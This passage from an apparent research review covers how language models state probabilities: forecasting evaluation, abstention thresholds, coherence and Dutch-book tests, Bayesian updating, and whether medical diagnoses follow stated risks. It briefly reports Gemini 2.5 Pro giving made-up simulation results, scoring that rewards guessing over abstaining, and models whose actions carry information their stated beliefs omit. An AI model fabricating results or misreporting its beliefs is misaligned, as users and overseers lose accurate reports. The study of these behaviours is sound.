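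Searching after the event can make forecasts look far too good. When Tao and colleagues repeated their searches later with date filters, one search service's results nearly revealed the outcome of 92% of the questions they checked. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.080 with those results. Wang, Wang and Deng screened web pages for later information. An archive collected before the forecast date gave about four fifths of the benefit of all their sources, so leaks are unlikely to explain most of their result.

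Older comparisons of models with human forecasters are out of date. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, in October 2025 GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 on ForecastBench, where lower is better, while superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.081. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap had probably closed. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, objects that the forecasters were given the market price on market questions, and that among those with enough questions to test, none reliably beat copying that price. The superforecasters' median didn't either, so the result reflects a limit of the market questions as much as of the models.

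### What OptimismBench measures

Calibration error ignores direction, so it cannot show whether a model expects good outcomes too often. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tried to measure this without knowing the right probabilities. They asked 16 models for the chance of success in 60 everyday situations and, separately, for the chance of failure. They defined

$$\text{Skew}=P(\text{success})-\big(100-P(\text{failure})\big)$$

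and called a positive value optimistic. Fourteen models had a Skew between +4.2 and +16.6. Claude Opus 4.6 had −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had −7.7. When the question stated the probability, every model repeated it and the Skew was zero.

Skew is the sum of the stated probabilities of success and failure, minus 100. Swapping the two probabilities leaves it unchanged, so it does not measure optimism. A model that assigns 40% to success and 75% to failure has a Skew of +15, even though its probability of failure is higher. A model that gives every venture a 95% chance of success and a 5% chance of failure has a Skew of 0. GPT-5.4-mini, with a Skew of +13.1, gave average probabilities of 57.3% for success and 55.8% for failure. Cho and Koshiyama attribute its score to inflation of both numbers.

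Most models tested gave probabilities for opposite outcomes that add up to more than 100%, a failure of coherence, which the next section covers. Post-training reduced this skew by 5.6 to 16.2 points in all five Qwen models compared before and after, and raised the skew by 15.2 to 40.9 points in all four Llama models.

### When answering pays

A model that may abstain can turn its confidence into a decision. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses $c$ points and abstaining earns nothing. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering is worth $p-c(1-p)$ on average, so it pays only if

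$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

When $c=4$, the threshold is 80%. An answer with a 70% chance of being right is worth 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.5, and one with a 90% chance is worth 0.9 − 4 × 0.1 = +0.5.

The rule works only if the confidence is accurate. Suppose the ten forecasts in the table were a model's confidence in ten answers. With $c=4$, the model would give the four answers it rated at 90%, get three right and one wrong, and score 3 − 4 = −1. Abstaining every time would score 0, and answering every time would score 5 − 20 = −15.

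Most tests deduct nothing for a wrong answer ($c=0$), so guessing can raise a score but not lower it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that this scoring rewards unwarranted guessing. In an earlier version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), they proposed telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake, which is 4 points when $t$ is 80%.

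### Whether models answer, refuse or guess

Models from 2024 adjusted too little to the stakes. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro graduate-level science questions with four options. With $c=4$, they refused only 4% to 16% of the questions. Six models, including smaller ones, averaged about −1.5 points per question under this rule, whereas refusing every question would have scored 0. They also refused, though rarely, when a blind guess would have had a positive expected score.

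The three models could handle the arithmetic. When asked to guess which of four identical boxes held a prize, under the same scoring, they refused at least 98% of the time. In a sample of 100 written answers, they calculated expected value in 95 cases with the boxes but in only four with the science questions. Asking for an answer, a confidence and a decision in three separate prompts raised the six models' average to −0.94, still well below 0.

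Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, hardly changed how often they abstained as the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 0.1 to 100 points. Telling the models to use their confidence made almost no difference. When the researchers themselves applied the threshold to each model's stated confidence to decide when it should abstain, every model scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more. But all ten scores stayed below zero, because the stated confidence was too high for the rule to work well.

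A model may also abstain often without following the threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models, always taking the most probable next token so that sampling added no variation. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and abstaining $t$, so a model should again answer only if its chance of being right exceeds the threshold $t$. At a threshold of 75%, telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

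Even when Moon told the models the chance that their answer was right, their choices barely depended on the threshold. Larger models may do better. Moon reports that in Kalai and colleagues' test, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four still scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

A model's confidence affects some of its decisions about whether to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured models' confidence from their token probabilities on 1,000 questions, then asked the questions again with an option to abstain. GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted when it would abstain in the second. A model that abstains on the questions it is least sure about can still set its confidence threshold too high or too low.

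Applying the threshold outside the model gives more control but needs good calibration. Moon corrected P(True) using questions with known answers and accepted an answer only if the corrected value exceeded the threshold. The share of questions answered was 46% at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But when the correction was based on one quiz collection and tested on another, the method could score worse than always abstaining.

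It is unclear whether training can teach a model to follow any stated confidence threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method for doing so and notes that an earlier attempt failed to make a model's behavior vary with the threshold. Moon trained a small model on thresholds of 50% and 90%. At 30%, a threshold it had not seen, it answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at 50%. At a 75% threshold, adding a request for a short reply raised the share it answered from 1% to more than 90%. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but at 75% it scored no better than it would have by always abstaining.

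## Coherence of stated probabilities

A model's stated probabilities are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. If a model gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain, its figures are incoherent whatever the weather turns out to be, because they should add up to 100%. Researchers can therefore check coherence without knowing any outcomes, whereas to measure calibration they have to know which statements came true.

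### Bets that win whatever happens

The laws of probability require that every probability lie between 0 and 1, and that a certain event have probability 1. When two events cannot both happen, the probability of one or the other must be the sum of their probabilities. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti connected these laws to betting in 1937. By his theorem, stated probabilities obey the laws exactly when no set of bets against them is guaranteed to win. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed win a Dutch book.

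In the theorem, each probability is the price, in dollars, at which a bettor may buy or sell a bet that pays \$1 if the event occurs. In the rain example, a bettor who sells both bets collects \$1.10 and pays out exactly \$1, because it either rains or it doesn't.

If the probabilities obey the laws, no combination of bets priced by them can win in every outcome, because each bet, and therefore any combination, has an expected value of zero by those probabilities. If the probabilities break a law, some set of bets guarantees a profit, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives one for each law. When a winning bet pays \$1, a bettor sells any bet priced above \$1 and buys a bet on a certain event if it is priced below \$1. If the probabilities of mutually exclusive events don't add up to the probability that one of them occurs, the bettor compares the total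 price of the separate bets with the price of a single bet that one of the events will occur, then buys the cheaper side and sells the other.

Philosophers disagree about whether this makes incoherence irrational. According to the same entry, an incoherent person can refuse to bet, and would be sure to gain if the bookmaker switched sides on every bet. Strict coherence can also be unreasonable, since it requires a probability of either 0% or 100% for any mathematical claim, and someone who has not checked a difficult claim might sensibly give it 50%. Studies of language models avoid most of this dispute because they use the bettor's profit only to measure how inconsistent a set of answers is.

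### Checks on linked questions

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for conflicts in the answers of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models. They used 24 pairs of uncertain events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They asked separately for the chance of each event, of both, of either, and of one without the other, and combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as

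$$P(A)+P(B\text{ and not }A)-P(A\text{ or }B)$$

When people answer such questions, sums with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms are near zero. Sums with one extra added term are positive, and sums with two extra are about twice as large. All four models showed the same pattern.

A pull towards 50% can make a model's stated probabilities incoherent. Suppose a model starts from coherent values of 30% for A, 20% for B without A, and 50% for A or B, but each answer moves a fifth of the way to 50%. The model then states 34%, 26% and 50%, so the first two add up to 10 percentage points more than the third, when they should equal it. The same pull leaves an event and its opposite adding up to 100%, because one figure rises by as much as the other falls. The pull therefore cannot explain why most of the models in Cho and Koshiyama's study gave success and failure a total above 100%.

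The larger models in each family were more coherent, but none was perfectly coherent. Zhu and Griffiths also asked each question five times at temperature 1 and found that answers varied most when they averaged near 50%. People show this pattern too, though answers near 0% or 100% have less room to vary.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten checks to forecasts of real events. In one check, which uses conditional probabilities, the chance that a bill passes multiplied by the chance that the president signs it if it passes should equal the chance of both. The researchers built 500 sets of linked questions for each check and asked every question separately. They counted a violation when the forecasts for a set were at least as exploitable as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite.

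By this standard, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-mini failed on 58% of the pairs of opposite questions drawn from forecasting websites. It failed on 24% of sets when the check only required the probability it gave for two events both happening to fall within certain limits.

Less coherent forecasters also tended to be less accurate, but this correlation was stronger for some checks than for others. The table shows the correlation between violation size and Brier score. A high positive value means that more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

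| Check | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Some checks may predict accuracy poorly because a forecaster can pass them without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues note that someone who always says 50% passes the check on opposites. The same person fails the conditional check, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

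Paleka and colleagues then adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts on linked questions to make them more consistent with each other. The forecasts became more coherent on the check used for the adjustment, but they did not reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate.

Any incoherent set of probabilities can be replaced by a coherent one with a lower average squared error whatever happens, but the guaranteed gain can be tiny. Changing 60% for rain and 50% for no rain to 55% and 45% lowers the average squared error by 0.0025, the square of the adjustment, whether or not it rains. The guarantee also covers only the average of the two forecasts. If it rains, the change from 60% to 55% made the rain forecast worse.

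### Fifteen models and fourteen questions about a stock

Checking one law of probability at a time can miss conflicts that appear only when several answers are combined. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, instead searched for the most profitable set of bets against all of a model's answers at once. They used 100 stock-days, each a stock on a particular date between August and December 2025. They gave the model the stock's previous 60 daily returns and asked for the probability of an event on the next trading day.

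Andrews and Sarkar measured returns in standard deviations and divided them into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. Every combination of ranges is an event, which makes 14 events excluding the impossible and certain ones. They asked each question in a separate session so the model could not see its other answers.

In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The probabilities for the two smaller ranges add up to only 0.7833. A bettor can exploit this with three bets that each pay a third of a dollar, buying the bets on the two smaller ranges and selling the bet on the full range. The purchases cost 26.11 cents and the sale brings in 27.22 cents. If the return falls between −1 and 1, one of the purchased bets pays what the bettor owes on the sold one. If it falls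 outside, none of the bets pays. Either way the bettor keeps about 1.11 cents, or 0.011 per unit staked, where the stake is the amount a bet pays if it wins.

To find the best set of bets among all 14 events, Andrews and Sarkar solved

$$\max_{\sum_i|b_i|\le 1}\;\min_j\;\sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability of event $i$, $b_i$ is the stake on it (negative if the bettor sells the bet), and $M_{ij}$ is 1 if event $i$ occurs in outcome $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The minimum finds the worst outcome for a given set of bets, and the maximum finds the bets whose worst outcome is best. This is a linear program, which computers can solve reliably. If the answer is zero, the 14 probabilities are coherent.

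The profit also measures the smallest correction that would remove every conflict. In the example, raising both parts by 1.11 percentage points and lowering the whole by the same amount makes them agree, and no smaller change would work.

The most coherent of the 15 models was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with an average profit of 0.002. Rounding to four decimal places can account for at most 0.00005 of that. The least coherent was Mistral Small 3.2, with an average profit of 0.199. On average, at least one of its 14 answers would have to change by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent. A program that always answered 50% would do only slightly worse, with a profit of 0.25.

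Accuracy varied much less than coherence, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence but only 32 in accuracy. The models' rankings on coherence and accuracy mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

The models' accuracy varies little in large part because a stock's next daily return is very hard to predict. A program that ignored the data and gave each range 25% would be perfectly coherent and would have a Brier score of 0.214 on these events every day. That is better than the least accurate model's score and only 0.018 worse than the most accurate model's. Incoherence by itself also raises the Brier score, which explains some of the correlation. Some models' training data may have covered the dates in the sample, which could improve their accuracy.

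### What made the answers conflict

Andrews and Sarkar ran their further experiments only on GPT-OSS-120B. Its answers were less coherent when the questions included events that linked two stocks. Adding 16 questions about both stocks together to the questions about each stock raised the profit by 0.0024. Adding questions can never lower this measure, so the researchers also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the events were linked. The profit was higher for the closely linked sets, by 0.001 when the events involved two stocks and by 0.002 when they involved two days.

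Irrelevant remarks could raise incoherence tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar tested seven, and most had a significant effect, including mentions of morning coffee and a phone battery at 70%. Incoherence rose most when the user said they felt optimistic about the stock or had a "gut" feeling that the probability was around 70%. Such remarks might reasonably change a forecast, but they should change all the linked forecasts together.

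Adding a count of past returns in each range made the model's answers more coherent, but telling the model to do the counting itself made them much less coherent. Naming the company or adding a news headline also reduced coherence.

At temperature 1, 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs, and averaging the runs reduced the profit only modestly, so random variation was not the main cause. A model can give the same answer every time and still contradict itself between questions. Grouping the questions had a much larger effect. Asking about an event and its opposite together lowered the profit, although asking about two less closely related events together raised it. When the model answered all 14 questions in one prompt, the profit fell almost to the level expected from rounding.

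### Answers from separate sessions

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same difference in forecasts of political, economic and other events. They asked three models 30 sets of linked questions. When they asked the questions in separate chats, more than half of the sets were exploitable for almost every combination of model and law. When they used a single chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

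A model's answers from separate sessions may not express one belief because the model normally has no record of its other answers. It works out each probability from the prompt, and a different question may lead it to different facts or a different starting estimate, so two reasonable answers can conflict. In a single session, a model that has given the probability of an event can subtract that number from 100% to get the probability that the event won't happen, even if the first answer was a guess. Coherence within a session may therefore show only that the model can do arithmetic. Incoherence between sessions is still a problem for anyone who combines the answers.

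Separate sessions do not always produce conflicts, as Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, showed with seven recent models. He tested whether a model's overall probability for an event equals the average of its probabilities in each possible case, weighted by how likely it thinks each case is:

$$\sum_s P(X\mid s)\,P(s)=P(X)$$

Here $s$ runs over the possible cases, and the rule is called the law of total probability. In one problem, several newspapers report on whether a factory will close. Based on the records, there is a 25.8% chance that one paper is careful. The chance of closure is 11.4% if that paper is careful and 37.4% if it is careless. The overall chance of closure must then be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 30.7%. Potash asked for each figure in a separate session and compared the model's direct answer with the one calculated from its other answers.

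He measured the gap in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. He also asked some questions in three wordings and estimated how much of the gap persisted across them, to separate lasting conflicts from unstable answers.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
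| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

The persistent gap can exceed the average gap because it gives more weight to large conflicts and comes from fewer questions. Based on these data, the persistent gap could be zero for Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and GLM 5.3. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but averaging repeated answers would reduce GLM's more than Gemini's.

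Longer reasoning was not associated with more coherent probabilities. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, and when Potash compared different wordings of the same question, the wordings that led models to reason more did not yield more coherent answers.

The models did best when the problem was simple and the prompt gave every number. They did worse when the prompt described sources in words such as "usually" and the claim had several linked parts. Claude Haiku 5.5's average gap on those problems was 0.80. Real forecasts resemble the harder problems because no prompt supplies all the numbers.

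The model's direct answer also tended to be less accurate when it conflicted with the answer built from the parts. When the gap between them was above 0.5, the direct answer was on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as when the gap was below 0.1. This follows partly from logic, because two answers that disagree cannot both be right. But the gap can't be used to tell which answer is more accurate. The answer built from the parts was closer to the truth in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* reports the opposite for estimates about populations, where adding up a model's figures for subgroups worked better than asking for the total.

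### Bayes's rule and new evidence

Probabilities can also conflict over time. Bayes's rule specifies how the odds of a hypothesis $H$ should change when evidence $E$ arrives:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

If a hypothesis has a 20% chance of being true, its odds are 1 to 4. Evidence that is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false raises the odds to 3 to 4, a chance of 43%.

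A forecaster who plans to depart from her own conditional probabilities when evidence arrives can also face a sure loss, according to an argument that *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) credits to the philosopher David Lewis. Suppose she gives a 50% chance of a cloudy morning and an 80% chance of rain if it is cloudy, but will lower the chance of rain to 60% once she sees clouds. A bettor sells her a \$1 bet on rain for 80 cents, to be refunded if the morning is clear, and buys it back for 60 cents if it is cloudy. The bettor also sells her, for 10 cents, a bet that pays 20 cents if the morning is cloudy. If it is cloudy, she loses 20 cents on the first bet and gains 10 on the second, for a net loss of 10 cents. If it is clear, she loses the 10 cents she paid for the second bet. The argument depends on assumptions about which evidence might arrive, according to the abstract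 of a 2019 paper by J. Dmitri Gallow on PhilArchive.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested the rule on base models, reading exact token probabilities so that sampling added no noise. In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers "social observers". For two possibilities $c_1$ and $c_2$ and evidence $x$, the expected and observed changes are

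$$\Delta_{\text{expected}}=\log\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)},\qquad \Delta_{\text{observed}}=\log\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)}-\log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}$$

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two over 6,460 comparisons. It rose steadily with model size, from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters.

A model that always updated half as far as it should would still score a perfect 1, because the coefficient doesn't measure whether updates are the right size. On average, all the models updated too little. For Llama 3.1 8B, evidence that should multiply the odds by ten multiplied them by about 2.9. Errors in measuring the expected changes would also make the updates look too small, so the true shortfall may be smaller.

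### When models follow the rule

Reasoning models can apply Bayes's rule almost exactly when a prompt supplies the numbers. Filbry and colleagues asked models to identify which of eight invented protein classes a sample belonged to, using up to six experiments. The prompt gave the starting probabilities and the chances of each result. Without reasoning, all five open models gave the right class a final probability at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, than did a program that used Bayes's rule and chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact answer, and Gemma 4 31B matched the program.

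A harder version required a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but had no way to run one and reported made-up results. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the program.

These tasks show that models can calculate with given probabilities, but not that their own beliefs follow Bayes's rule. To test those beliefs, Filbry and colleagues had models play twenty questions to identify an animal, and compared each model's updates with its own estimates of how likely each answer was for each animal. Reasoning helped here too, but only Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, also found that models' beliefs did not consistently follow Bayes's rule. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*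 (2026) reports that every model tested departed from Bayesian updating in courtroom-style persuasion games, even when told to follow it.

### Beliefs that move predictably

A Bayesian does not expect new evidence to raise or lower their probability on average. If they give rain a 50% chance now, and think they are equally likely to say 80% or 20% after seeing the morning sky, the average is still 50%. If the two figures were 80% and 40%, the average would be 60%, so they should already be saying 60%. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), covered in the next section, tests a version of this property on medical tasks.

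In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in one sequence. Its average probabilities should have stayed the same, because its own answers were not new evidence. Instead, the averages drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the sequence with five answers from separate runs removed most of the drift.

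In laboratory optimisation tasks, *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models over-reacted to new data. One of its measures compares how far a model's beliefs move with how much its uncertainty falls. For example, a model that goes from 50% to 80% and back to 50% has changed its belief twice but is as uncertain as when it started. Imran and colleagues found that models under-reacted, but they tested small base models on short sentences, so the direction of the error may depend on the model and the task.

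### The weight behind a probability

Two people can state the same probability and be right to respond differently to the same evidence. Suppose one has seen one head in two tosses of a coin, the other has seen 20 heads in 40, and both started out thinking that every bias was equally likely. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, Bayes's rule gives the next toss a chance of heads of

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

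Both people say 50%. After one more head, the first should say 60% and the second only 51%.

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much weight models give to evidence they have already seen. They gave models either a full record of 64 tosses or a one-line summary of the counts, then added 16 new tosses and measured how far the estimate moved. Both formats contain the same evidence, so a model should weigh it as 64 tosses in either case.

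Nine open models, answering without reasoning, gave the record the weight of between 20 and 53 tosses, and the summary the weight of between 9 and 151. The largest model, Qwen3.5-397B, came no closer to 64 than the smallest. It gave the summary the weight of 9 tosses when asked how many of the next 100 would be heads, and 25 when asked for the chance of heads on the next toss. When three of the models reasoned first, they wrote out the counts and added the new tosses, and then gave both formats the weight of between 58 and 67 tosses.

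Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 treated both the summary and the record as worth close to 64 tosses, but GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the weight of the record. This matters for chatbots that replace a long conversation with a short summary to save space, because the model may give the same answer from either but revise it much more or less readily when new evidence arrives.

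## Whether actions follow stated beliefs and preferences

A model can state coherent, well-calibrated probabilities and still act inconsistently with them. In one session it might estimate a 10% chance that a patient has heart disease, and in another it might diagnose the same patient with heart disease. Researchers look for such mismatches by asking for the probability and the action in separate sessions, so that the model cannot fit the action to a number it has just written.

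An action that seems to contradict a model's stated probability may still be rational, because the best choice also depends on how bad each kind of error is. A doctor who considers a missed case 20 times as bad as a false alarm should diagnose a disease whenever its probability is above about 5%, so a diagnosis at 10% may be sensible. Researchers therefore collect many pairs of probabilities and actions, and check whether any single set of preferences would make all the actions rational.

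### Diagnoses and stated risks

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues applied this design to four medical tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. They tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5, and counted GPT-5's minimal and high reasoning settings as two models. Each task had 200 cases, and each model saw every case five times. A model's stated probability for the same patient had a standard deviation of about ten percentage points across repeats.

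In one session the model gave the probability that the patient had the condition. In another it indicated whether it could make a diagnosis, and which one it would make if it had to. The possible actions were to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer.

The definition of a rational agent was generous. Let $\theta$ be the patient's true condition, $P(\theta)$ the agent's belief about it and $u(a,\theta)$ the value of action $a$ in that condition. The agent picks the choice probabilities $q_a$ that maximize

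$$\sum_a q_a\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,u(a,\theta)-C(q)$$

The cost $C$ allows a language model to vary its choices instead of always taking the best action. One version of $C$ gives softmax, and every random utility model also fits the definition. The researchers don't need to know $u$ or $C$, so they don't have to assume what utility the language model assigns to a missed case.

### Why the outcome should add nothing

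Suppose a model states a 30% risk of a condition for each of 100 patients, then diagnoses it in 40 of them and rules it out in 60. If the 30% reflected all the model's information about their health, the diagnoses should add no information about who has the condition, and it should be equally common in both groups. The rate in the two groups doesn't have to be 30%, because the test doesn't require calibration.

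Suppose that 20 of the 40 (50%) have the condition, but only 12 of the 60 (20%) do. The diagnoses then contain information that the stated probability left out, and Yamin and colleagues describe such agents as ones that "know more than they say".

In general, the action and the true outcome must be independent given the stated probability. The patient's description enters the formula only through $P(\theta)$, so two patients with the same $P(\theta)$ must get the same choice probabilities. Learning which of them is ill then doesn't help predict which one the model diagnosed.

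All 16 pairs of model and task failed a statistical test of this rule. To measure the size of the failures, Yamin and colleagues trained one program to predict the outcome from the stated probability alone and another to predict it from both the probability and the action. The table shows how much including the action reduced the average squared error. Zero would mean that the action did not improve the prediction.

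| Task | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18% | 10% | 22% | 15% |
| Infant crying | 6% | 7% | −3% | 11% |
| Fever | 0% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Diabetes | 0% | 1% | 0% | 30% |

The action clearly helped in only eight of the 16 pairs by this measure. The paper's abstract describes the discrepancies as small for the strongest models, which is fair for fever and diabetes but less so for heart disease. Some of the zeros may also make the models look better than they are, because if a model made nearly the same diagnosis for everyone, its diagnoses would give the second program almost no information.

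The strict test may be too easy to fail. It compares cases with similar stated probabilities, but five runs of one patient share the same outcome and usually the same action, so the repeats can look like a link between action and outcome. The paper describes a safeguard against this for the prediction programs but not for the strict test, which may be why the test and the programs disagree so often.

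Noise in the stated probabilities would also make a coherent model fail. Suppose a model's underlying estimates are accurate, at 20% for half its patients and 40% for the other half, and it diagnoses anyone above 30%. The probability it states is ten points too high or too low at random. The patients with a stated probability of 30% are then an even mix of the two groups, and the model diagnoses only those with an underlying estimate of 40%. Its diagnoses therefore contain information that the stated probability does not. An error of ten points is about as large as the variation between runs in this study. The failures show that one stated number doesn't fully capture what drives a model's decisions, but they don't show that the model lacks a coherent belief.

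Correcting the model's stated probabilities for miscalibration did not help, and often made the failure larger. This is expected, because such a correction replaces each probability with a better calibrated one but cannot separate two patients to whom the model gave the same probability.

The formula also assumes that an agent's values depend only on the action and the outcome. A model might diagnose older patients more readily because it treats a missed illness as worse for them. If its stated risks also gave too little weight to age, it would fail the test even if those stated risks matched its beliefs. Yamin and colleagues accept this limitation because if values could depend on every detail of a case, some set of values would explain any behavior.

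### Whether diagnoses rise with the stated risk

An agent that states random probabilities and acts at random passes the independence test, because its actions are unrelated to the outcome. A second test therefore checks whether the agent's actions change with its stated probabilities in the right way.

With three actions, the test is more complicated than counting diagnoses. A model might reasonably rule the condition out when the risk is low, defer when it is moderate and diagnose when it is high, so the share of deferrals would rise and then fall as the risk increases. The test therefore scores each action by how much better it is when the patient is ill than when the patient is well, and requires the average score to rise with the stated risk. In this invented example, ruling the condition out scores 0, deferring scores 0.5 and diagnosing scores 1.

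| Stated risk | Rules it out | Defers | Diagnoses it | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.05 |
| Middle | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.45 |
| High | 5% | 15% | 80% | 0.88 |

Yamin and colleagues sorted the stated probabilities into five groups and searched for scores that would make the average rise from each group to the next. The average clearly rose in nine of the 16 pairs. In six others, the data were consistent with either a rise or no change. Llama 4 Scout on fever was the only clear violation, and no model showed a clear rise on diabetes.

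Because the search allows any scores, a model that diagnosed the healthiest patients and cleared the sickest would pass. Its choices would fit an agent that prefers to be wrong. The random agent doesn't fail either, since its average score stays flat.

Yamin and colleagues prove that no outside test can check more than these two conditions without assuming what the model values. If both hold, some near-rational agent with the stated beliefs would behave exactly as the model does. Even then, the model might not hold those beliefs, because a model that misreported its beliefs skilfully enough would also pass.

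In the first of two further checks, the researchers told the models they would be scored on squared error, which should not change an honest answer. The stated probabilities of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 moved no more than they did between ordinary runs. Llama 4 Scout's moved by about 22 points, compared with about 10 between ordinary runs.

The second check had the model state a patient's overall risk, and also the risk for each possible value of some further fact, such as an age group. It tested whether the overall risk obeyed the law of total probability, described in the previous section. The models usually broke this law by much more than a simple statistical program trained on the true probabilities did. No model was consistently the best, and those whose actions fitted their stated risks did not necessarily do well on this check. A model can act on its stated probabilities even when they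 break the laws that rule out sure-loss bets.

### One inferred belief behind sixteen answers

If any single answer is a noisy sign of what a model believes, combining many answers should give a better estimate. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) did this for nine models, using cases from three domains: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might be the hidden werewolf in a party game, and social science experiments in which either of two conditions might produce the higher average.

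Each domain had 500 cases, and the models answered 16 separate prompts about each case. One prompt asked for a probability, two asked for a likelihood on a five-step scale, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The models could reason before every answer. The outcomes were uncertain, and the answers could also vary because they were sampled at temperature 1.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case has one hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. The stated probability equals $z$ on average. The chance of answering yes to decision $j$ is

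$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}=\alpha_j+\beta_j\ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where $\beta_j$ is positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. The point at which yes and no are equally likely is the model's actual threshold for that decision. For example, with a threshold of one third and a $\beta$ of 4, the model says yes 6% of the time when $z$ is 20% and 94% of the time when it is 50%.

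They fitted these curves on most of the cases and tested them on the rest. For each new case, they inferred $z$ from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, a version of AUROC that also works for answers on a scale and on which guessing scores 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and those for weaker models scored much lower.

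A single hidden number was enough for the predictions, since adding a second or using more flexible curves did not improve them. For the best models, the stated probability alone had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. This fits the smaller failures in the medical study, where the stated risk also contained most, but not all, of the relevant information.

Smolin and Wilder also repeated the independence test using the inferred belief instead of the stated probability. For the most capable models, the remaining connection between decisions and outcomes was small, averaging less than 5% relative to the outcome's base rate. Much of what looks like hidden knowledge in a model's actions may therefore be noise in its stated probability.

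### Three descriptions of the same decision

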